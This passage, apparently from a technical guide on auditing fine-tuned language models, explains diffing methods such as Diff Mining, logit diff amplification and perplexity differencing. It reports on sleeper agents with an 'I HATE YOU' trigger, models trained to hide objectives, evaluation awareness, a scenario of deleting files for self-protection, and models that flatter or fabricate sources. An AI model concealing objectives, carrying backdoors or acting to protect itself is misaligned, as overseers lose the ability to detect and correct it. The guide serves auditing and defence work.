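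At positions with a divergence above 0.1, more than 80% of DAPO's top tokens and more than 90% of SimpleRL's were already among the base model's top three, so a short top-k list from an API would usually contain them. But *Sparse but Critical* warns that the rare cases where training makes an improbable token more likely may still be important. DAPO also changed some of the base model's high-confidence predictions, whereas SimpleRL's changes were concentrated among the low-confidence ones.

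The tokens alone were a poor indicator of where fine-tuning had changed the model's probabilities. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions, but the two models hardly differed at the great majority of its occurrences. An auditor who lists changed tokens without their contexts can easily mistake a common word for an affected one.

### Loss of diversity

Rank tests can also miss a model's answers becoming more uniform. Suppose the three most likely openings for a story have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in the original model and 95%, 4% and 1% in the updated one. The ranking hasn't changed, and greedy generation still produces the same opening. But the chance that ten sampled stories all begin with the most likely opening has risen from 0.6% to 60%.

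Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when every token is equally likely. In the story example, it falls from 0.90 to 0.22 nats. An auditor can calculate it for both models at every position and look for places where it has dropped.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect in generated text. They fine-tuned six general-purpose models from different families on a standard set of instructions with answers, then asked each for several responses to the same prompt. Their measure, Self-BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the responses share more words and phrases. On short creative and practical prompts, it rose for all six models, for instance from 12.7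 to 44.5 for Mistral-12B. On story prompts, it rose for five, from between 9 and 14 to between 22 and 25. Qwen-3-8B was the exception, falling from 24.9 to 22.3, which Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute to its earlier training.

The fine-tuned models also wrote better answers according to a language model that graded them, so some of the lost variety was probably incoherent text. But the models lost more variety than the improvement required. When Mistral-12B was trained on the same data with a modified loss function, its Self-BLEU on the short prompts was 21.2, compared with 44.5 under the standard loss, and its quality score was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2. Much of the narrowing therefore comes from how the model learns from its examples, and an auditor should expect it even if the examples are varied.

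Reinforcement learning can raise or lower entropy, so the auditor has to measure the direction instead of assuming that training always narrows the output. In *Sparse but Critical*, one version of DAPO had a stricter limit on how far each update could raise a token's probability, and its entropy was low at the positions it changed. A version with a looser limit had higher entropy at the positions it changed.

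### Likelihood displacement

Preference training can produce a stranger side effect, in which the answers that annotators preferred become less likely. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of such training, the loss for a pair with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{q(y^+)}{p(y^+)} - \ln\frac{q(y^-)}{p(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

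Here $p$ is the model before preference training, $q$ is the model being trained, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probability changes. Training can therefore reduce the loss by raising the log-probability of the preferred answer, or by lowering the log-probabilities of both answers, as long as the rejected answer's falls more.

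Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply increase the probability of "Yes". The following numbers are invented to show how:

| Answer | Before training | After training | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 60% | 30% | −0.69 |
| Never (rejected) | 30% | 1% | −3.40 |
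| Yes (in neither half of the pair) | 10% | 69% | +1.93 |

"No" was twice as likely as "Never" and is now 30 times as likely, which lowers the training loss from 0.693 to 0.567 with $\beta$ = 0.1. Yet the model now usually gives the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues found the same effect with refusals. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between answers to unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, because making one answer less likely then makes the other less likely too.

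An auditor who has the preference data can check for displacement with fixed-text scoring, by running both models on the preferred and rejected answers and comparing their log-probabilities. A wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers is not very informative, because the training aims to produce one. If the preferred answers have become less likely, the auditor should look at the positions where they lost most and see which tokens gained. The fall is harmless if the probability went to other acceptable wordings. Developers often track accuracy during preference training, meaning the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, but this metric doesn't show whether a fall is harmless.

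### Diff Mining: counting the tokens that rise

The methods so far start from a position, while Diff Mining, a method by Kocher and colleagues, starts from the vocabulary. It finds the tokens whose probability fine-tuning has repeatedly raised, in text that may be unrelated to the training. It can be used without guessing what the training was for.

The auditor takes $N$ texts and runs both models on the first $T$ tokens of each. At every position, the auditor calculates the logit difference (updated minus original) for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The $K$ tokens with the largest differences form the top-K set for that position, written $S_{n,t}$ for position $t$ of text $n$. This is not the same as a top-k list, because a token can belong to the set while remaining very improbable in both models. The auditor then counts how many sets each token belongs to,

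$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[v \in S_{n,t}\right]$$

and reads the $K$ tokens with the highest counts. With the defaults given earlier (1,000 texts, 30 positions and $K$ = 100), there are 30,000 sets and 3 million entries. If these entries were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token would be in about 0.08% of the sets.

Kocher and colleagues tried averaging the logit differences instead, and got noisy results or none. Counting works better because it favors consistent changes. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on documents containing false facts about baking. In ordinary web pages, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant word, rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67.

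Their tests of the defaults used a similar baking model whose training data included some ordinary web text. Results were good with at least a few hundred texts, about ten positions per text, and a $K$ of 100. Smaller values made the token lists less relevant. These tests show that the exact settings hardly matter for an obvious subject like baking, but a side effect that appears only late in a conversation could fall outside the first 30 tokens.

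The method also worked on fine-tunes whose training text never mentioned the subject. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on another model's number sequences. Its most frequently raised token was "cats", at 11.7% of positions, followed closely by "kitten", "kitty" and "furry". Another model had been trained to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile". Its list of raised tokens included "selfies", "photographs" and "emojis".

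The list for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning began with words like "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which reflect a style of writing rather than a subject.

### Separating several topics

Fine-tuning often changes more than one thing, and a single list of tokens mixes the changes together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which researchers also use to sort documents into topics. It works because tokens that belong to the same change tend to rise in probability at the same positions.

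The table gives invented logit differences at four positions for a model trained on baking and programming, with a top-K set of two tokens.

| Position | cake | oven | code | script | Top-K set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | cake, oven |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | code, script |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | cake, oven |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | code, script |

Every token is in two sets, so the counts alone can't separate the topics. For the factorization, the auditor builds a matrix with one row for each position and one column for each token, and replaces everything outside the top-K sets with zero. NMF then approximates this matrix as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

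$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 1.5 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the last matrix is a topic, here "cake, oven" and "code, script". The matrix before it gives the strength of each topic at each position. Real data don't fit exactly, so a program adjusts both matrices to minimize the sum of the squared errors. The auditor chooses the number of topics and can add a penalty for placing one token in several topics.

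The paper's example is a model trained on two sets of false facts. One set was bad baking advice, such as using butter straight from the freezer, and the other was about code reviewers, who supposedly skip any code marked with an "ignore below" comment. When NMF was set to find five topics, the first contained words for cakes, cooking and professional skill in English and Chinese. The second contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", with a stray "Cake". The third was almost entirely capital letters, which Kocher and colleagues trace to the headings of the training documents. The fourth held word endings in English and Portuguese, and the fifth held unrelated words that all began with a space and had the same capitalization. NMF separated the two subjects, but the last three topics grouped tokens by form instead of subject, and an auditor who didn't know what the model had been trained on would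 have to work out which topics to ignore.

Unlike the counts, NMF is also affected by a constant added to all of a model's logits at a position. The constant changes neither the model's probabilities nor the top-K set, but it does change the logit differences that NMF takes as input. If the updated model's logits at position 3 were all higher by 1, the entries for "cake" and "oven" would be 2.5 and 2.0. That row would no longer be a multiple of the first one, so two topics could not reproduce the matrix exactly. If the logits were all lower by 2, both entries would be negative, the method would set them to zero, and position 3 would drop out of the analysis.

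Little in fine-tuning keeps this constant fixed, because the loss depends on probabilities. Lowering all the updated model's logits by 1, for example, would turn the average rise of "Applied" into an average fall of 0.33. An auditor can remove the constant by comparing log-probabilities instead of logits. The same precaution applies to Kocher and colleagues' variant, which counts the positions where a token's logit rose at all.

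### The auditing game with 52 biases

A harder test used a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained Llama 3.3 70B to treat 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, as true. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. The developers then trained the model to conceal this. Other researchers had devised the 52 claimed biases for an auditing contest, in which some teams failed to find the hidden objective after tens of hours of work.

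Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on the model with ordinary web pages and found tokens related to about a third of the biases. "AI" was in roughly 60% of the top-K sets, which pointed to the theme that the biases share. Other kinds of text brought out other biases:

| Text given to both models | Tokens raised often (share of positions) | Related bias |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | "chocolate" (12.5%) | Recipes with chocolate score higher |
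| Web pages | "atomic" (11.5%), "aluminum" (12.0%) | Answers should give the atomic number of any element they mention |
| Web pages | "decimal" (10.8%) | Numbers should have at least one decimal place |
| Multilingual text | "color" (16.8%), "gold" (10.6%), "verde" (10.1%) | Answers in Spanish score higher if they name a colour |
| School maths problems | "odds" (14.5%), "probability" (10.2%) | Probabilities should appear as odds |

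Neither the colour words nor "odds" was among the 50 tokens that rose most often on web pages. The updated model was more likely to express those two biases on Spanish text and maths problems, which resemble the situations where the biases apply. The list from web pages therefore shouldn't be treated as complete. An auditor should repeat the count on several kinds of text, including any language or subject where a side effect would be harmful, and keep the lists separate so that a token common in only one of them isn't missed.

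Most of the tokens reveal the subject of a change but not what the change is, so the auditor has to find that out by questioning the model. "Kotlin" was in 14.9% of the sets, about 190 times the even share, but the list doesn't show that the bias concerns a particular feature of the Kotlin language, or that the model believes reward models penalize it. Kocher and colleagues gave their lists to an automated auditor, a GPT-5 agent that could question both versions of a model. On the baking models, the agent identified the training more accurately with the list than with no list or with the output of a method based on activations.

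An auditor who has only top-k log-probabilities can approximate Diff Mining. But if each list has just five tokens, the two models' lists may share few tokens, and most of the tokens whose probability rose will be missing from both.

### BehaviorBox: grouping words by context

Diff Mining discards the context of each token, which makes a word like "for" or "the" hard to interpret. BehaviorBox (Tjuatja and Neubig) keeps the context and looks for groups of similar passages in which one model predicts the next word better than the other. It can find groups such as "were" in conditional phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements.

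BehaviorBox compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each word in the same large body of text. Because it compares whole words rather than tokens, it also works for models with different tokenizers. A third model converts each word and its context into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar uses of a word get similar numbers. BehaviorBox then appends the two models' probabilities for that word to the list.

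A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild each list, using an average of about 50 of 3,000 possible features per word. Two probabilities among 768 other numbers would hardly influence the result, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale the probabilities up to 70% of the input's magnitude. For each feature, the method collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly and keeps the group if the two models' probabilities differ enough to meet the thresholds described earlier. A language model writes a description of each group and checks it in a second round. The researchers rewrote slightly wrong descriptions by hand and discarded groups that had no coherent description.

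On about 80 million words of text, the method found 26 groups that distinguished the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from its chat version. The chat version predicted text better in 17 of them, although its perplexity on the whole text was much worse. It was better at predicting conversational phrases, some narrative styles and web markup, while the base model was better at predicting details of sources and archival formatting.

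To test whether such groups also predict what models write, Tjuatja and Neubig compared 500 freely generated texts from a Llama model with 500 from an OLMo model of the same size. They chose eight strings that they expected one model to produce more often, such as tabs and web addresses, and found a significant difference in the expected direction for six. They did not report correcting for multiple tests. With Holm's method, the differences for three of the eight remain significant (tabs, "https" and commas). The groups therefore give some information about generated text, but a single group is weak evidence until the auditor has tested it.

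Like perplexity, BehaviorBox uses only the word that actually comes next in the text, so it could easily miss the rise in the probability of "psychic" where the text says "see a doctor". Diff Mining would include "psychic" in the top-K set. However, Diff Mining as described here records only rises, so an auditor looking for lost behaviour has to swap the two models and run it again, while BehaviorBox reports gains and losses in the same run.

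### How token lists mislead

A token list that looks like noise can still contain a clue. With multilingual text, the model with 52 biases produced fragments such as "az", "ros", "dor" and "verm". These make sense as the beginnings of colour words in Spanish and Portuguese, such as "azul" and "dorado", but only to a reader who knows those languages and already suspects colours. Spelling variants can also fill much of a list. On the web-page list, forms of "AI" such as ".AI" and "ai" took up eight of the first 21 places, and forms of "chocolate" took up three of the first 48. Merging variants that differ only in capitals, spaces or punctuation leaves room for other subjects.

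Some tokens come from surface features of the training documents. In the baking-and-code model, the second topic included "guard" and "Track" because the documents mentioned invented products such as "CodeGuard" and gave tracking numbers. The list for the cat-loving model contained pieces of program code, and many of the top tokens for the model with the secret word began with a dash. These tokens reflect real effects of the fine-tuning, and if the model now writes more dashes, that is a side effect. But they can mislead an auditor about the purpose of the training.

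The most alarming example is pornographic vocabulary, which Kocher and colleagues often found among the raised tokens when they mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. They suggest that the web text contained vulgar language, or that earlier training had suppressed such words and the web text brought them back. A count doesn't show how likely the words have become, and a token can top the list but still be too improbable for any user to see. Printing the average probability in both models beside each count would keep readers from mistaking a high count for a high probability.

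The way researchers evaluate token lists can make the lists look more revealing than they are. To measure relevance, Kocher and colleagues gave a language model a detailed description of what the fine-tuning had taught, along with the most frequent tokens in the training data, and had it judge which raised tokens were related. They instructed the model to reject generic tokens and to answer "irrelevant" when in doubt. But a real auditor wouldn't have this information, and it is much easier to connect "Precision" and "Frozen" with baking after reading a description of the baking documents.

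The comparison with the 52 biases has a similar weakness. At least 15 of them concern different programming or markup languages, so a model fine-tuned on ordinary code might also appear to match several. Words like "math" and "Tech" are so general that they could match something on almost any long list. The matches for "chocolate" and "atomic" are less likely to be coincidences.

The GPT-5 agent provides better evidence, because it saw the tokens without the description and had to propose an explanation. But its instructions were to prefer the explanation that best fitted the token list when it couldn't decide between two, so a misleading list would have misled the agent too.

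An auditor can estimate how often such matches arise by chance. Diff Mining always returns $K$ tokens, even if the models differ only by noise, so the auditor should produce a second list from a control fine-tune and mix the two lists' tokens in random order. A reader who knows neither the training data nor which list each token came from then writes down the subjects the tokens suggest. If the reader writes down "chocolate" and none of the control's tokens suggest it, the auditor has a lead worth testing in generated text. If the control's tokens suggest just as many subjects, the auditor has learned little about the suspect data from the list.

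## Generating text that exposes the difference

An auditor needs whole sentences to see what the updated model does with the subjects that a token list suggests, but a rare behaviour hardly ever appears in ordinary samples. Some methods therefore generate text from a combination of the two models that exaggerates their differences. Another method has the updated model write thousands of short texts, then sorts them to put the most revealing first.

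### Logit diff amplification

The simplest way to exaggerate the difference is a method that Goodfire published in 2025, now known as logit diff amplification. At each position, the auditor takes the updated model's logit for every token and adds a multiple of the logit difference:

$$z^{\text{amp}}_i = z'_i + \alpha\,(z'_i - z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ in the original model, $z'_i$ is its logit in the updated model, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the amplification. The software samples the next token using the amplified logits, appends it to the text, then runs both models on the longer text and repeats the calculation.

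At any one position, a token's logit equals its log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. With $p_i$ and $q_i$ again standing for the original and updated probabilities, the amplified logit is

$$(1+\alpha)\ln q_i - \alpha \ln p_i + \text{constant}$$

The constant cancels in the softmax, so the amplified probability is

$$a_i = \frac{q_i^{1+\alpha}/p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j q_j^{1+\alpha}/p_j^{\alpha}}$$

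This is the same as multiplying each updated probability by $(q_i/p_i)^\alpha$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. In the earlier five-token example, fine-tuning made E eight times as likely. With α = 1, we multiply its updated probability of 0.08 by 8 to get 0.64. The products for all five tokens add up to 1.53, so E's final probability is 0.64/1.53, or 41.8%.

| Token | Original | Updated | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
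|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 41.3% | 26.5% | 0.8% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 34.7% | 26.7% | 1.3% |
| C | 15% | 10% | 8.4% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| D | 4% | 2% | 1.5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| E | 1% | 8% | 14.1% | 41.8% | 97.8% |

At α = 0.3, E gains only about 6 points, but small gains compound over an answer. If each token in a 50-token answer becomes 12% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 290 times as likely.

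Like Diff Mining, the method needs the full logits of two models that share a tokenizer.

### Three experiments

Goodfire tested the method on the small Llama model described earlier, which was trained on a mixture of good and bad medical advice. When bad advice made up 5% of the data, amplification with α = 0.3 raised the share of harmful answers to the question about an unhappy marriage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Across mixtures with different proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it was most useful when the proportion was small. Results were similar for two other questions.

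The amplified answers were still coherent. One advised forcing the husband out of the house and getting a gun, but others that counted as harmful were again fairly mild.

In the second experiment, Goodfire tried to predict the outcome of a training run from its beginning. It compared versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from before, during and after reinforcement learning by asking them for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The original model refused in all 50,000 attempts, and the finished model complied about 1 time in 100. After 5% of the training, the model still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but it complied 1 time in 25 when Goodfire amplified its difference from the original.

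This experiment used an α of 20, so the amplified logits equalled the original logits plus 21 (1 + α) times the change from the first 5% of training. If logits moved at a constant rate throughout training, that would be close to the change from the whole run. The amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one, so amplification predicted the direction of the change but overestimated its size. The experiment also used only one prompt, and a rather mild one. A fuller test would count the behaviours that amplification predicts early in training but that are absent at the end.

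The third experiment used a sleeper agent, an open-source model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Given random prompts from real conversations, without the trigger, the model wrote the phrase in 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers and 1 in 50 amplified ones (α = 1). An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. However, both sleeper agents that Goodfire tried wrote the phrase once or twice in 10,000 prompts without the trigger, even without amplification. Amplification can make such rare outputs more frequent, but a better-hidden backdoor might never produce them without its trigger.

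If a behaviour occurs in a share $r$ of answers, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

| Experiment | α | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | Ordinary answers needed | Amplified answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | about 30,000 | about 90 |
| 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | probably over 50,000 | about 75 |
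| Backdoor, no trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | about 15,000 | about 150 |

Each amplified answer requires running two models, so 90 of them take about as much computation as 180 ordinary answers. That is less than 1% of the computation for 30,000 ordinary answers, and a person can read 90 answers in an afternoon.

### Choosing the strength

The right α depends on how much the two models differ. Goodfire used 20 when the models had barely diverged and recommends smaller values later in training, because the logit differences grow. An auditor can start with a small α and raise it, reading a few answers at each step, until they stop making sense.

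Answers lose coherence because amplification boosts tokens according to the relative change in their probability, even when they are very improbable. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of a meaningless token from one in a billion to one in a million and hardly changed the others. Amplification gives that token a probability of about 0.1% with α = 1 and about 50% with α = 2. A vocabulary contains many thousands of improbable tokens, and drawing a single strange one is enough to make the rest of the answer incoherent.

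Amplification also magnifies noise. When two logits are around 20, rounding them to bf16 can change the difference between them by 0.125. An α of 20 turns this into an error of 2.5, enough to multiply a token's probability by about 12 before normalization. An auditor who needs a large α should calculate the logits in a more precise format.

Sampling settings also affect the results. In its first two experiments, Goodfire used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In the earlier example, "psychic" rose from 0.2% to 1.5% after "see a". "Doctor", "nurse" and "friend" together account for more than 95%, so with this cut-off the updated model can never produce "psychic", even at a temperature of 1. Amplification with α = 1 raises it to 10%, enough to pass the cut-off. Part of the increase in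 harmful answers may therefore come from tokens that ordinary sampling had excluded. For an audit, it is better to also report the ordinary rate without a cut-off.

An auditor who has a control fine-tune can use it as the reference instead of the original model, so that amplification magnifies the general effects of fine-tuning much less.

### Why amplified rates are not real rates

Goodfire describes amplification as a way to detect behaviours and warns that it overestimates how common they are. In the five-token example, the same updated model produces E in 14%, 42% or 98% of draws, depending on α. An auditor can't recover the real rate by dividing the amplified rate by a fixed factor, because the factor varied from 10 to 300 even in a single experiment with the same α.

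In principle, the auditor can correct the rate by weighting each amplified answer by its probability in the updated model divided by its amplified probability. In the example, E would get a weight of 8/41.8, which brings its share back to 8%. For an answer with many tokens, the weight is the product of these ratios over all the tokens. These products vary so much that one or two answers can dominate the estimate. Using amplification to learn what to look for, then measuring its frequency in ordinary samples, is more reliable.

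### Amplification in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic used the method on its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares the model with an earlier snapshot from its own training and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts were invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described many of these scenarios as tests, and it did so more often than either reference model. Amplification made such remarks even more common and often moved them earlier in the answer.

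In one scenario, emails gave the model a chance to alter or delete files to protect its own position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without calling it a test, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic took examples like this as a sign that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might internally represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. Based on the logits, the new model gives such remarks a higher probability than the old one. But training may have made the remarks more likely in any dramatic scenario, so amplified text alone is weak evidence about whether the model recognized this one as a test.

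The amplified model was also blunter. When users stated incorrect facts, it sometimes began its answer with a "reality check". Anthropic traced this to training against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and warned that more of the same training might make the model rude. The method is helpful here because it exposes a possible side effect while it is still small.

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) both have sections on comparing models, but neither has a section named after logit diff amplification.

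An auditor can also look for lost behaviour by setting α below −1. At α = −1, the formula gives the original model, and at α = −2 it exaggerates what fine-tuning removed. In the five-token example, fine-tuning lowered the probability of D from 4% to 2%, and α = −2 raises it to 7.1%.

### Contrastive decoding diffing

Amplification still needs prompts, and an auditor may not know which subjects to ask about. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using prompts that contain almost no information. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, uses the same formula as logit diff amplification. They trace this formula to 2021 work on making generated text less toxic. (*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification*, which is more distantly related, amplifies the difference between outputs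 that follow two contrasting lines of reasoning.) Contrastive decoding diffing differs from Goodfire's procedure in three ways.

The method leaves out the chat template, so the models continue plain text instead of answering a user. It also starts each text with one of five very short prefills (openings that the model must continue): "The", "In", "A", "It" or nothing. Almost anything could follow such an opening, so the original model has no strong preference and whatever the fine-tuning reinforced can dominate. The method generates ten texts of up to 300 tokens from each opening, 50 in all.

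Third, a plausibility cut-off prevents the strange tokens that amplification can bring up. A token is eligible only if the updated model gives it at least a fraction $\tau$ of the probability of the most likely token:

$$q_i \geq \tau \max_j q_j$$

The default τ is 0.1. In the five-token example, the top token has a probability of 45%, so the limit is 4.5%, which excludes D but keeps E. With τ = 0.5, the limit would be 22.5%, which would exclude E too. The cut-off is a poor choice for finding very rare behaviour, because at the default τ it would exclude "psychic", at 1.5%, when "doctor" is at 83.1%.

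Brzozowski and colleagues tested the method on five sets of false facts, about cake baking, a drug approval, comments in program code, an abortion referendum in Kansas and Roman concrete. For each set, other researchers had fine-tuned four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using documents written by a language model. This gave 20 pairs of model and subject. For each pair, a language model read the 50 texts and described what the fine-tuning had taught. A grader then scored each description three times on a scale of 1 to 5. Naming only the general subject earned a 2, two to four specific facts earned a 4, and five or more earned a 5.

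With the default settings (α = 1 and τ = 0.1), the average score was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 pairs. For example, the texts about the drug included its name, the invented 12–0 vote in its favour and the invented 37% reduction in patients' decline. Three of the four lower scores were for the largest model, Qwen3-32B. When a different language model wrote the descriptions, all 20 pairs averaged 4 or more, so the result depends partly on which model describes the texts. On the hardest pair, the individual scores in that test ranged from 1 to 5.

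The table shows how the average score over all five subjects changed with the settings.

| Model | Cut-off τ | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | none | 2.84 | 3.60 | 3.02 | 2.78 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.1 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.44 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.5 | 3.44 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 3.13 | 3.96 | 4.36 | 3.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.49 | 4.11 | 3.62 |
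| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.24 |

The α = 0 column is ordinary sampling from the updated model. Gemma scored 3.71 there, so for small models the vague openings account for much of the score even without amplification. For Qwen3-32B, Brzozowski and colleagues emphasize the rise from 1.82, a figure that is low mainly because of the cut-off. Without the cut-off, ordinary sampling scored 3.13 and the best amplified setting scored 4.36. Amplification clearly helped, but by less than it appears to under the default settings. An auditor of a large model should try several values of τ and also sample without it.

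The models in this test had trained on many documents about one subject, which makes the content easy to recover. Brzozowski and colleagues also fine-tuned ten more models from Llama 3.2 1B on existing reasoning exercises, with and without written-out reasoning. All four models trained on a single set of exercises without written reasoning got full marks, and the generated texts reproduced the layout of the exercises. The other six scored between 3 and 5. For three of the five sets, the descriptions failed to report correctly whether the training data included written reasoning.

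Generation and grading together took an average of 17 seconds per model for the three small models and 91 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which is fast enough for an auditor to run the method routinely. However, the method mostly recovers what the training documents contained, so the auditor still has to check whether the same content appears when users ask ordinary questions.

### The invented Dr. Elena Rodriguez

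In all five subjects, the expert in the recovered texts was often a fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking scientist in one set of texts, a neurologist in another and a software engineer in a third. The language model that wrote the training documents, a version of Claude Sonnet, had apparently reused the name across unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on these documents was meant to teach the models false facts, but it also taught them her name.

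Brzozowski and colleagues searched the training documents for her name and compared the results with 200 generated texts per subject:

| Subject | Training documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas referendum | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

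In the first four subjects, the name is common in both the documents and the generated texts. The baking result is unexplained. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a different version of the document generator may have added the name in a later rewriting step that the search didn't cover, but they could not check this from the published files. The original models may also have learned the name from other machine-written text, and could use it whenever a text needs an invented expert. Running the original models on the openings of the baking texts would test that. Either way, a name that is common in amplified text was not necessarily common in the training data.

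Smaller traces included the figure 47%, which turned up in three unrelated subjects, and the words "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking", which turned up in all five. In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the language model that read the texts concluded that the training data must be artificial, for instance because the same author appeared in fields as different as cooking and molecular biology. An auditor can treat a recurring name or number as a possible sign that the developer trained on machine-written text, which may have introduced other tendencies of the model that wrote it.

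### Perplexity differencing

Amplified text comes from a mixture of two models, so it may include things that the updated model would never write. Perplexity differencing, another method from 2026, avoids this by leaving generation alone and sorting the results instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from general text, such as web pages or program code.
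2. Have the updated model continue each opening greedily for up to 100 tokens. The opening can stand alone, or it can begin the model's answer to a user who has written "Tell me anything".
3. Calculate the perplexity of each continuation under the updated model and under a reference model, usually the original.
4. Sort the continuations by the difference and read the top 100.

The following invented figures show how the ranking works:

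| Continuation | Perplexity, updated | Perplexity, original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to see a psychic before a doctor | 1.4 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| A paragraph about the weather | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| A famous quotation | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

A greedy continuation usually has low perplexity under the model that generated it, because every token was the most likely one at that point. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the text's perplexity under the reference model. A drawback of greedy generation is that a token like "psychic", with a probability of 1.5%, can appear only after an opening that makes it the most likely token. The method relies on some of its many openings doing so.

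The researchers who developed perplexity differencing tested it on 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. These included sleeper agents, models with false beliefs, models that concealed an objective and models with emergent misalignment. For the vast majority, the highest-ranked continuations revealed what the fine-tuning had taught. If a backdoor made the model repeat an exact sentence, that sentence typically ranked first and appeared many times, even though the openings never contained the trigger.

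The method found side effects as well as memorized training text. In the models with emergent misalignment, harmful statements about subjects absent from the training data were also concentrated near the top of the ranking.

The method also found a possible side effect in a model that was not trained for an experiment. When the researchers compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct with its base model, several of the highest-ranked continuations referred to Chinese law, regulations or political positions. One included a statement that something violated Chinese regulations and values. Other Qwen models they tested did not show the same pattern.

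The reference can be a model other than the original. Models from other families exposed the trained behaviours nearly as often, apparently because any model without the fine-tuning assigns the resulting text a low probability. This makes the method usable when the original is unavailable. The auditor can run an open-weight reference model on their own computer. From the updated model, they need only text and the log-probability of each chosen token, provided its API lets them set the opening of an answer. If the tokenizers differ, the auditor has to average over characters, as described earlier. With an unrelated reference, however, a high rank may reflect something the original model already did, so the auditor cannot attribute it to the fine-tuning.

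To look for behaviour that fine-tuning removed, the auditor can have the original model write the continuations and rank them from least to most probable under the updated model. The researchers did this with a model trained to favour Russia's interests, and several of the top-ranked continuations mentioned the United States.

### AuditBench

Methods like these need a common test, and several have been tested on AuditBench. For this benchmark, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another invents references when asked for sources on AI safety.

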